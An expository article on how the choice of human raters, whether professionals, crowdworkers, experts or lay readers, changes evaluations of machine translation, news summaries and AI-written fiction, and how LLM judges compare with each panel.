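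The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For English–German, where lower scores are better, the two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 points. A third human version, in which linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could, averaged 1.41, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. In WMT's original evaluation, these three human translations had placed first, fourth and last out of ten. For Chinese–English, the one human translation that WMT had ranked came last out of nine.

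The machines came very close to the human translators on some English–German documents but were far behind on others, and the different machines mostly struggled with the same documents. A study that happened to sample the easy documents could have found something like parity even with good raters.

### The same scale for both panels

Both the raters and the method differed from WMT's original evaluation, so the raters may not have caused the change in ranking. Freitag and colleagues therefore ran two more evaluations, one with crowdworkers and one with professionals, using a simple scale from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Both groups saw the source text and could scroll through the rest of the document. The professionals were a different group of six from those who marked errors.

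The crowd and one group of professionals both used the 0–6 scale, so comparing their scores shows the effect of the raters. The other professionals marked errors instead, so comparing their marks with the first group's scores shows the effect of the method.

Here are the two panels' results on the 0–6 scale for Chinese–English:

| Translation | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) | Rank difference, squared |
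|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 1 |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 25 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 4 |
| WeChat AI | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 16 |
| Tencent | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5.5) | 0.25 |
| OPPO | 5.07 (4) | 3.99 (5.5) | 2.25 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 36 |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 25 |
| DiDi | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 0 |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 0 |

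Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With n items and a difference d between each item's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 109.5, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 109.5) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 657/990, or about 0.34. The crowdworkers ranked THUNLP first and one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked THUNLP seventh.

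For English–German, the panels ranked six of the ten translations identically. The crowd put the paraphrased human translation fifth instead of third, Tohoku third instead of fourth, OPPO sixth instead of fifth and Tencent fourth instead of sixth. The squared rank differences sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/990, or about 0.94.

The same formula applied to the other published rankings gives:

| Rankings compared | English–German | Chinese–English |
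|---|---|---|
| Crowd (0–6) and professionals (0–6) | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Professionals (0–6) and professionals (error marking) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Original WMT ratings and professionals (error marking) | 0.43 | −0.05 |

When the raters were professionals, both methods produced almost the same ranking of the systems. This helps evaluators on a budget, because giving a single score takes less work than marking every error. Error marking still adds detail, and the two methods agreed only moderately on individual segments (a correlation of about 0.5 on a different measure, Kendall's tau).

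The 0.94 for English–German overstates how well the crowd did. The crowd scored the two ordinary human translations 0.15 and 0.30 points higher than the professionals did, but scored the machines 1.16 to 1.53 points higher. The second-best human translation led the best machine by 0.95 points in the professionals' scores and by only 0.09 in the crowd's. The crowd got the order nearly right but made the machines look almost as good as people, and a claim of parity depends on the size of the gap. Hiring more crowdworkers would not correct this leniency, because they share it. Crowdworkers and experts also disagreed in ratings of news summaries.

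One weakness of the comparison is that the crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals three, so the crowd's averages are noisier. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two crowd averages over 2,000 Chinese segments would have a standard error of about 0.03. Eight of the ten crowd averages lie within 0.12 points of each other, so some neighbors could have changed places by chance. But the professionals put Human B 0.31 points above THUNLP, while the crowd put it 0.08 below, and noise of that size can't explain the reversal. The professionals' order also looks stable, since the six other professionals who marked errors reproduced it almost exactly.

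Like the ICC, a rank correlation tends to be lower when the items are close together. The professionals' scores for the eight Chinese–English systems span 0.14 points, against 0.63 for the seven English–German ones, so the crowd had a harder ranking task in Chinese–English. Language skills may also have contributed. All the raters were native speakers of the target language, and German crowdworkers who read English well are presumably easier to find than English-speaking ones who read Chinese well. A weak grasp of the source language may therefore explain part of what looks like a lack of translation training.

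Better credentials did not guarantee a good ranking either. WMT's original English–German ratings came from a mix of researchers and translators, but their ranking of the systems has a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking from error marking, compared with 0.90 for the crowdworkers' ranking on the 0–6 scale. The design of the original evaluation is a likely reason. It had fewer than one usable rating for every two segments, and raters scored different subsets of documents for different systems, so a system's rank could depend on which of its documents were scored.

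Professional ratings also require a large sample to rank systems reliably, and the size needed depends on the language pair. Freitag and colleagues estimate that closely reproducing their full ranking (an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9) takes about 950 error-marked segments per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

### Who rates translations now

WMT has since moved toward marking errors. In 2025 it used MQM for two language pairs and a lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for the other 14. In ESA, raters highlight major and minor errors without sorting them into types, then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the raters in its abstract as "professional annotators", but its list of who rated which language is more varied. For the 15 language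 pairs that had a human translation, the table below shows, by type of rater, how often that translation finished in the top group, the best translations that the statistical tests could not separate from one another.

| Raters | Language pairs | Human translation in top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Chinese, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | 5 of 6 |
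| Linguists, annotators, researchers and students recruited by Charles University | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian | 0 of 3 |
| "Expert crowd" of bilingual people with good records on the platform Toloka | English to Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | 1 of 6 |

In-house staff of the AI company Cohere rated the remaining pair, English–Italian, which had no human translation.

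The pattern fits the idea that professionals still notice things other raters miss. Professionals rated the human translation significantly better than every machine in four of their six language pairs, and in Korean it tied with two machines. But the type of rater varied with the language, so differences between the languages may explain some of the pattern. Machines are probably weaker in Icelandic and Estonian, which have less text to learn from, and different agencies supplied the human translations, so some may have been better than others. English–Chinese also goes against the pattern, because the professionals ranked ten machines above the human translation.

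One machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-annotated 40 documents from the Serbian evaluation and found that the official raters had left nonexistent words unmarked and flagged correct passages as errors. The researcher thought the official scores might have underrated the human translation. Even so, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall that year, remained clearly ahead of it. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that careless rating doesn't explain every case where a machine translation outscores a human one.

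Agreement between raters would not have identified the better panels. The scores from the three platform workers who rated Egyptian Arabic had a correlation of 0.96, while those from the 39 professionals who rated Chinese had a correlation of 0.23. For Maasai, a language of Kenya, the correlation among the four raters was 0.17, and they gave the human translation 9.6 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that translations into Maasai are largely unusable, but with such low agreement, unreliable ratings could also partly explain the low scores.

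*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests the choice of raters more directly. It repeated WMT's ESA method in a nearly identical setup, but required better-qualified raters. They marked 3.34 errors per segment, against 0.65 for WMT's raters, and spent about two and a half minutes on each segment instead of 34 seconds. A more demanding method introduced in the study raised the count to 4.66, a much smaller increase than the one from changing the raters. The study concludes that the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of method. A higher count doesn't always mean a better evaluation, since an overzealous rater can flag matters of taste, but a rater who spends only 34 seconds on a paragraph probably misses some errors.

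The need to find raters also limits which subjects WMT covers. Kocmi and colleagues chose domains such as news, social media, speech and fiction partly because people without subject knowledge can judge them. Their results are therefore weak evidence about translations of patents or medical records, where a rater might need to know both the language and the field. Fiction got the highest scores in 2025, which surprised them. One explanation they offer is that a method based on marking errors can give a top score to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

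At WMT, human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) and for 6 of 15 in 2025. The languages changed and the 2025 texts were deliberately harder, so the decline is only a rough sign of progress in machine translation.

For 2026, the organizers announced a "contrastive" version of ESA, in which raters evaluate "multiple translations at once" (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). This should make it easier to keep a rater's severity from favoring one system. WMT (2026) doesn't specify the raters' qualifications in its task description, but it thanks several organizations that supplied raters in 2025, including Charles University, Toloka, Microsoft and Cohere, so the panels were probably mixed again.

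WMT also encouraged its translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned no human translation for many language pairs. That makes it harder to test whether professionals can tell human translations from machine ones, because many of the human translations are now partly machine-written. Corrected machine output may differ greatly from translations written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge to rank the 2026 entries. Corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have penalized translators for departing from the structure of the source, much as Freitag and colleagues suspected crowdworkers of doing. The FACET paper notes that only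 human judgments can separate these explanations.

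## News summaries: two panels and the automated judges checked against them

Crowdworkers and professionals who rated machine translations at least agreed on which systems were weakest. The two panels that rated news summaries agreed on almost nothing, and the same LLM judge looked fairly good or useless depending on which panel researchers compared it with.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected the ratings. Their dataset, also called SummEval, contains 1,600 summaries, because 16 systems each summarized the same 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

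- coherence: the sentences form an organized whole
- consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary
- fluency: each sentence is grammatical and properly formatted
- relevance: the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest

Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. They were therefore specialists in the technology, not editors or journalists. In translation, Toral and colleagues counted similar researchers as non-experts. The crowdworkers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. They lived in English-speaking countries and earned about $12 an hour.

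Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds. After the first round, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49, so a team that chose its panel by agreement would have chosen the crowd. The experts then rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, while able to see their colleagues' scores. This raised their alpha to 0.71. Some of the increase probably came from correcting slips and some from raters adjusting their scores to be closer to each other's, which doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate.

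When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores for each summary, the correlation between the two panels was close to zero. They illustrate the difference with three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Panel | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
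| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but contains the phrase "camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts marked down the summary with the false statement for consistency and the repetitive one for fluency. The crowd gave middling scores throughout, and rated the accurate but repetitive summary slightly lower for consistency than the one with the false statement. These examples are hand-picked, but they fit a wider pattern in which the crowd scored all four qualities similarly.

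The experts' ratings also depend on the domain. A program that copies an article's first three sentences does well on news. The experts rated it above the human-written reference summaries on all four qualities, for example 4.16 to 3.26 on coherence. Many of the reference summaries were bullet points run together, some with links to other stories.

### One judge, two results

Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test automatic metrics. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), Narayanan tested an LLM judge against both panels. The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. It scored all 1,600 summaries on each quality, and Narayanan correlated its scores with each panel's average ratings.

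| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge would look like a reasonable substitute for people in a paper that reported only the first column, and worthless in one that reported only the second. Either paper could truthfully report that the judge had been checked against human ratings.

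The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness doesn't explain the second column. Using a bigger judge doesn't help predict the crowd's scores either. Narayanan tested six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, though not at every step, while the average correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

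### Correcting for noisy ratings

Noise in the ratings pulls correlations toward zero, so two panels might look unrelated just because both are unreliable. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if neither panel's averages contained random error. If the two panels' averages have reliabilities R₁ and R₂,

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

For coherence, Narayanan estimates the reliability of the three experts' average score at 0.792 and that of the five crowdworkers' average score at 0.829. The observed correlation between the panels is 0.040, and correcting it for unreliability gives 0.040 / √(0.792 × 0.829), or about 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.01 for consistency, 0.06 for fluency and 0.09 for relevance.

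Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.04 only if both reliabilities were about 0.07. The experts saw one another's scores, which probably inflated their reliability somewhat, but this makes little difference. If we take their first-round alpha of 0.41 as a rough reliability for one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.68 for three, and the corrected correlation for coherence is still about 0.05.

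So the usual check on human ratings would have approved both panels.

### What the scores vary with

Narayanan suggests another check, which does reveal the problem. SummEval exists to compare systems, so a useful panel should give some systems consistently better scores than others. The share of the variance that comes from differences between systems is called eta squared (η²):

η² = variation between the systems' average scores / total variation in scores

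Suppose that two systems each summarize two articles, and two panels give these average scores:

| | Experts, article 1 | Experts, article 2 | Crowd, article 1 | Crowd, article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both panels' overall average is 3. The experts' scores differ from it by 2, 1, −1 and −2, so the total variation, the sum of the squared differences, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The experts' averages for the two systems are 4.5 and 1.5. If each score is replaced with its system's average, all four differ from 3 by 1.5, and the squared differences add up to 9. The system therefore accounts for 9/10 of the variation in the experts' scores. The crowd's average is 3 for both systems, so the system accounts for none of the variation in its scores, and the articles account for all of it. Even if every crowd member gave exactly these scores, their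 perfect agreement would not make the panel useful for choosing between A and B.

The real shares are less extreme:

| | Experts: system | Experts: article | Crowd: system | Crowd: article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 30% | 14% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Consistency | 34% | 5% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Fluency | 24% | 9% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Relevance | 18% | 23% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 6.2% |

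The last row is a chance baseline, since even random scores would produce small differences between groups. Narayanan estimated it by repeatedly shuffling the scores. The crowd's scores differ between articles more than chance would predict, but show no detectable differences between systems. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that, in the same data, experts agreed with each other much more than crowdworkers did when ranking the systems on relevance.

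A panel can pass this check without being valid. Differences between systems account for about 34% of the variation in the summaries' lengths (on a logarithmic scale), compared with an average of 27% for the experts' ratings, so a rater who only counted words would pass more easily than the experts. The check also matters only when the goal is to compare systems. A newspaper that wanted to know which stories are hard to summarize would look at the article column instead.

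### Possible causes of the divergence

The article being summarized accounts for only 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, and about 6% is expected by chance, although Narayanan describes the ratings as varying mainly by article. The ratings' reliability of about 0.83 implies that another five crowdworkers of the same kind would reproduce most of the variance. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed about must therefore be specific to individual summaries. Nobody has identified what it is, but it wasn't length, which correlated with the crowd's scores at between −0.01 and 0.09.

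It also wasn't a general impression of quality that spread across all four ratings. In that case, the crowd's overall scores should have tracked the experts', but the correlation between them is only 0.07.

A mix-up in the data could produce this pattern. If the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five scores for each summary would still agree and differences between articles would remain, but any link to systems, length or the experts' scores would largely disappear. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Narayanan's checks could not have detected it. They counted the ratings and reproduced the published agreement figures, and moving a summary's five scores together leaves their agreement unchanged. Comparing the panels' average scores for whole articles would be one test, since these should still be related if both panels react to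 the same features of an article.

Only the experts had a second round, so the panels may have diverged partly because of this difference in procedure and not just because of who the raters were. Narayanan therefore warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work. The result shows that the two panels are not interchangeable, but not which one is right.

The result also comes from only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. Narayanan checked 13 resources that researchers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval allows the full comparison for individual items. The rest lack two identifiable panels, did not have both panels rate the same items, or have other gaps. Some release only a combined score, so readers cannot tell whether two groups of raters disagreed.

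### Whose judgment a judge reproduces

In SummEval, the judge agreed more closely with the experts, but an earlier study found the opposite. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered them, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better. Ten registered dietitians compared the diet answers, ten clinical psychologists compared the mental health answers, and ten lay users per subject compared the same answers. The researchers also told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field (an "expert persona").

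| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

The explanations suggest why the experts and the judge differed. GPT-4 tended to favor the more detailed answer. The experts often preferred a shorter one that a client could follow, and they objected to content that the judge accepted. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had trained GPT-4 largely on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

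The figures for the judge are weaker evidence than they look. They are all multiples of 4%, or one question in 25, which suggests that the researchers compared the judge's choice with each group's majority. If so, the persona changed the result by a net one question for each group in each subject, which is too little to show that personas move a judge toward experts and away from lay users. The larger gap in dietetics, between 80% and 64%, would be 20 questions against 16, which could easily be chance. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between groups, but 25 questions per subject could not produce one that small.

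*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) compared judgments from 11 models with human ratings from 20 datasets. Where people had rated items on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. This difference may come from the tasks, because the two groups mostly rated different datasets. For instance, experts scored translations, while non-experts scored how plausible a reply was in a conversation.

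One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by both kinds of panel, and the pattern does not hold there. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd. Llama 3.1 70B was slightly closer to the experts and Mixtral 8x22B slightly closer to the crowd, but all these values were negative, meaning that the models agreed with both panels less than expected by chance.

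Newer automated judges agreed more closely with trained raters than with lay raters on a task with specific criteria. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Raters scored how far each reply soothed the poster, offered another way to see the situation ("reframing"), or endorsed the poster's version of events. Two annotators from a university's counseling program rated 60 replies, and lay people rated 90, with about three lay raters per reply. The two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, had weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the trained annotators' average, but 0.30 to 0.42 with the lay average.

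Here noise does matter. The reliability of a single lay rater was 0.29 for soothing and only 0.08 for endorsement. For an average of three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.55 and 0.21. Weighted kappa is not quite a correlation, but as a rough guide, dividing by the square root of each panel's reliability gives:

| | Judges and trained raters, corrected | Judges and lay raters, corrected |
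|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.71–0.76 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Endorsement | 0.83–0.86 | 0.75–0.88 |

Noise could explain the whole gap on endorsement, although the corrected figure is very uncertain with a reliability as low as 0.08. A gap remains on soothing after the correction. The lay raters may have understood the criterion differently, or the judges may have learned a standard closer to the counselors'.

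These studies differ in too many ways to show what makes a judge agree with experts. The 2024 judge was older, and its task was vaguer because it only had to choose the better answer overall. The judges in SummEval and the study by Chi and colleagues had definitions of each quality. A definition written by specialists probably makes a judge agree more with specialists, whatever preferences it acquired in training. The same uncertainty applies to other automated graders, such as the one for OpenAI's GDPval.

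An automated judge can also follow written criteria more literally than experts do. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score SummEval's summaries. Their alphas with the experts were between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. Capitalization is the likely cause. The prompt specified summaries without formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lowercase. The dataset's definition of fluency also requires correct capitalization, yet the experts gave most systems an average above 4.7 out of 5. The experts apparently all understood that they should ignore the lowercase, but the judges had no instruction to do so.

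Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency, which is compatible with these negative alphas. A judge's overall severity doesn't affect correlation, but alpha is lower for a judge that gives 3 wherever the experts give 5. The models also contained the information needed to match the experts. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activations, and it reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60 on summaries not used in training. This suggests a judge that scores poorly on such a test may need better instructions or some calibration, not necessarily replacement.

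### Items on which people disagree

Even within one panel, raters often give the same item different scores, and researchers usually test a judge against the average or median of their scores. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show that the apparent advantage some studies have found for judges over people on the most disputed items can be an illusion. They reanalyzed three software engineering benchmarks in which people had rated short descriptions of code, notes explaining code changes, and the readability of code.

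Three people rated how adequately each description covered the code's content. On items where all three gave different scores, their alpha was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median was 0.45 for Java programs and 0.41 for Python. The researchers had selected these items because the three people disagreed, so agreement among them was bound to be low, whereas GPT-4-turbo's scores played no part in the selection. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo is the better rater.

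He and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a person in the judge's place. They set one rater aside, selected the items on which the other two disagreed, and compared the first rater's scores with the median of those two. This rater also seemed to beat the other two, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting disputed items can therefore make an ordinary human rater appear better than other human raters.

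Averaging human ratings can also make an automated judge look better than it is. A median of several ratings contains less noise than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. On code readability, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine computer science students, while the students had an alpha of only 0.23 with one another. The human figure rose to 0.40 when He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight. This removes the judge's apparent advantage, although with only 124 pieces of code, the students' lead over the judge is not statistically significant.

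When He and colleagues used this fairer baseline and included all the items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human raters on every quality. More capable models did not reliably do better. On whether descriptions covered the code's content, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.46 to 0.59. The much older GPT-4-turbo had alphas of 0.58 and 0.63, and people had 0.75 and 0.84. Two methods that combine several AI raters matched the students on readability, but not on most other qualities.

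Stronger models have appeared since, and low agreement with a panel doesn't always mean a judge is worse. Whether a description covers what a program does is partly a question of fact, and a capable model may notice an omission that all three raters missed. In a test based only on agreement, noticing it would lower the model's score. Researchers would have to check the disputed items against the code to find out who was right.

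## Literary writing: trained writers and general readers

Literary merit is at least partly a matter of taste, so researchers cannot check disputed ratings against a program or other source. Studies of AI fiction and poetry have reached opposite conclusions. The usual summary is that lay readers often prefer the AI text and literary experts prefer the human one.

### Studies that differ in more than their judges

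*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares earlier studies. The table below covers the five that used human judges. The percentages show how often the judges favored AI texts.

| Texts | AI writer | Human writer | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-word film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | Film databases such as Wikipedia | Business students | AI ahead (58%) |
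| Poems | GPT-3.5 | Canonical poets | Lay readers | AI ahead |
| Comic stories | 12 models | Writing students | Writing students | About equal (23%) |
| 600-word film synopses | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | Critics, editors and scholars | Human ahead (13%) |
| Short stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | Writing professors, agents and authors | Human ahead (2%) |

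AI did do better with lay judges in these studies, but the human writing it was compared with also varied. Both expert panels compared AI with professional authors, while the business students compared it with lightly edited database entries. Only the poetry study had lay readers judge AI against great writers. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) notes that those readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but that long fiction remains difficult for AI.

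The choice of AI systems also affects the results. In the study of comic stories, GPT-4 had the highest average scores and outscored the human writers on most criteria. The 23% figure is low because it also covers 11 other models, several of them weak. Someone could therefore use the same ratings to argue that AI writes these stories better than humans or worse.

### The same pairs, two kinds of reader

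A study can isolate the effect of the judges only if both kinds of reader judge the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading US programs that award the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words, with three writers assigned to each author. For each excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should say.

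GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same assignments as prompts. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the summary. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three of the 28 MFA writers and 19 or 21 of the 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair, making 10,920 comparisons in total. The general readers came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

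| | MFA readers: odds ratio | MFA readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained writers and general readers reach opposite judgments about the quality of text from prompted AI. Both groups prefer the AI text when the model is fine-tuned, general readers by a wider margin.

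### Reading the odds ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 means the two odds are equal. Here it divides the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI excerpt on quality 70% of the time, so the odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 for the AI excerpt and 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 for the human one. The odds ratio is 2.33 / 0.43, or about 5.4.

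In a choice between two texts, the second set of odds is just the first turned upside down. If p is the share of choices that go to AI,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers' ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but these readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

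Counting by majority vote also enlarges the gap. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to analyze the same MFA judgments, but counts the excerpt chosen by at least two of a pair's three readers as the winner. Human excerpts won 82.7% of the prompted pairs on quality, with 73% of the individual votes.

That analysis used a smaller lay panel of 131 people. After fine-tuning, experts chose the AI writing in 62% of pairs and lay judges chose it in 69%. This difference was not statistically significant, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. With 516 general readers, the remaining gap in quality judgments (58% against 70%) was clearly significant, so the smaller study had probably missed a real difference.

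### How far the result depends on the texts

The average for prompted AI combines quite different results for three models. MFA readers chose Claude's excerpts on quality 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19%. The 95% confidence interval for Claude is 33% to 54%, which includes 50%, so a study that tested only Claude would have found no significant expert preference for human writing. General readers chose Claude 60% of the time, GPT-4o 62% and Gemini 50%.

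The fine-tuned result is based on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human ones. The confidence intervals account for differences between readers but not for chance variation in the excerpts the model produced. The interval of 52% to 64% around the MFA readers' 58% is therefore probably too narrow.

Results also varied by author. Readers chose the AI text on quality 93% of the time for Cheryl Strayed but 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro. On style, they chose it 99% of the time for Roxane Gay but 18% for Tony Tulathimutte. These figures pool the two panels, and 63 of the 72 judgments per author came from general readers, so the figures are weak evidence of experts' taste.

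Some of the improvement may come from editing rather than fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4o correct errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, and they regenerated any that copied an author's text or left out required content.

### Clichés and the reversal

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the MFA readers' change of mind mainly to the removal of habits that mark AI prose, especially clichés. The readers' written explanations support this. Three of them compared a human imitation of Junot Díaz with Gemini's, and all objected to Gemini's sentimentality or overwrought metaphors, such as "a suffocating blanket of remorse". When three MFA readers compared the same human imitation with the fine-tuned model's, they all found the model's closer to Díaz.

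To measure clichés, the researchers had a Claude model list the possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently checked the list. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to phrases both checkers accepted as clichés. The researchers also ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

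MFA readers were less likely to choose writing with a higher Pangram score. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third variable, attributed 16.4% of this link to cliché density. Three stylistic features, including cliché density, together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for cliché density fell to 1.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

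So about three-quarters of the link between Pangram scores and quality remains unexplained. The link also mostly reflects the MFA readers' preference for the human excerpts, because Pangram scores nearly all human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI excerpts close to 1. Moving from 0 to 1 on Pangram has the same odds ratio for quality as AI authorship, 0.13. A better test would be to add clichés to human excerpts, or remove them from AI ones, and see whether the experts' choices change.

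### Agreement within each panel

Chakrabarty and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

| | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The MFA readers' kappa of 0.67 implies that all three readers made the same choice for about three-quarters of the pairs. Their 58% therefore reflects that they thought the AI excerpt clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others, and were seldom torn between the two texts.

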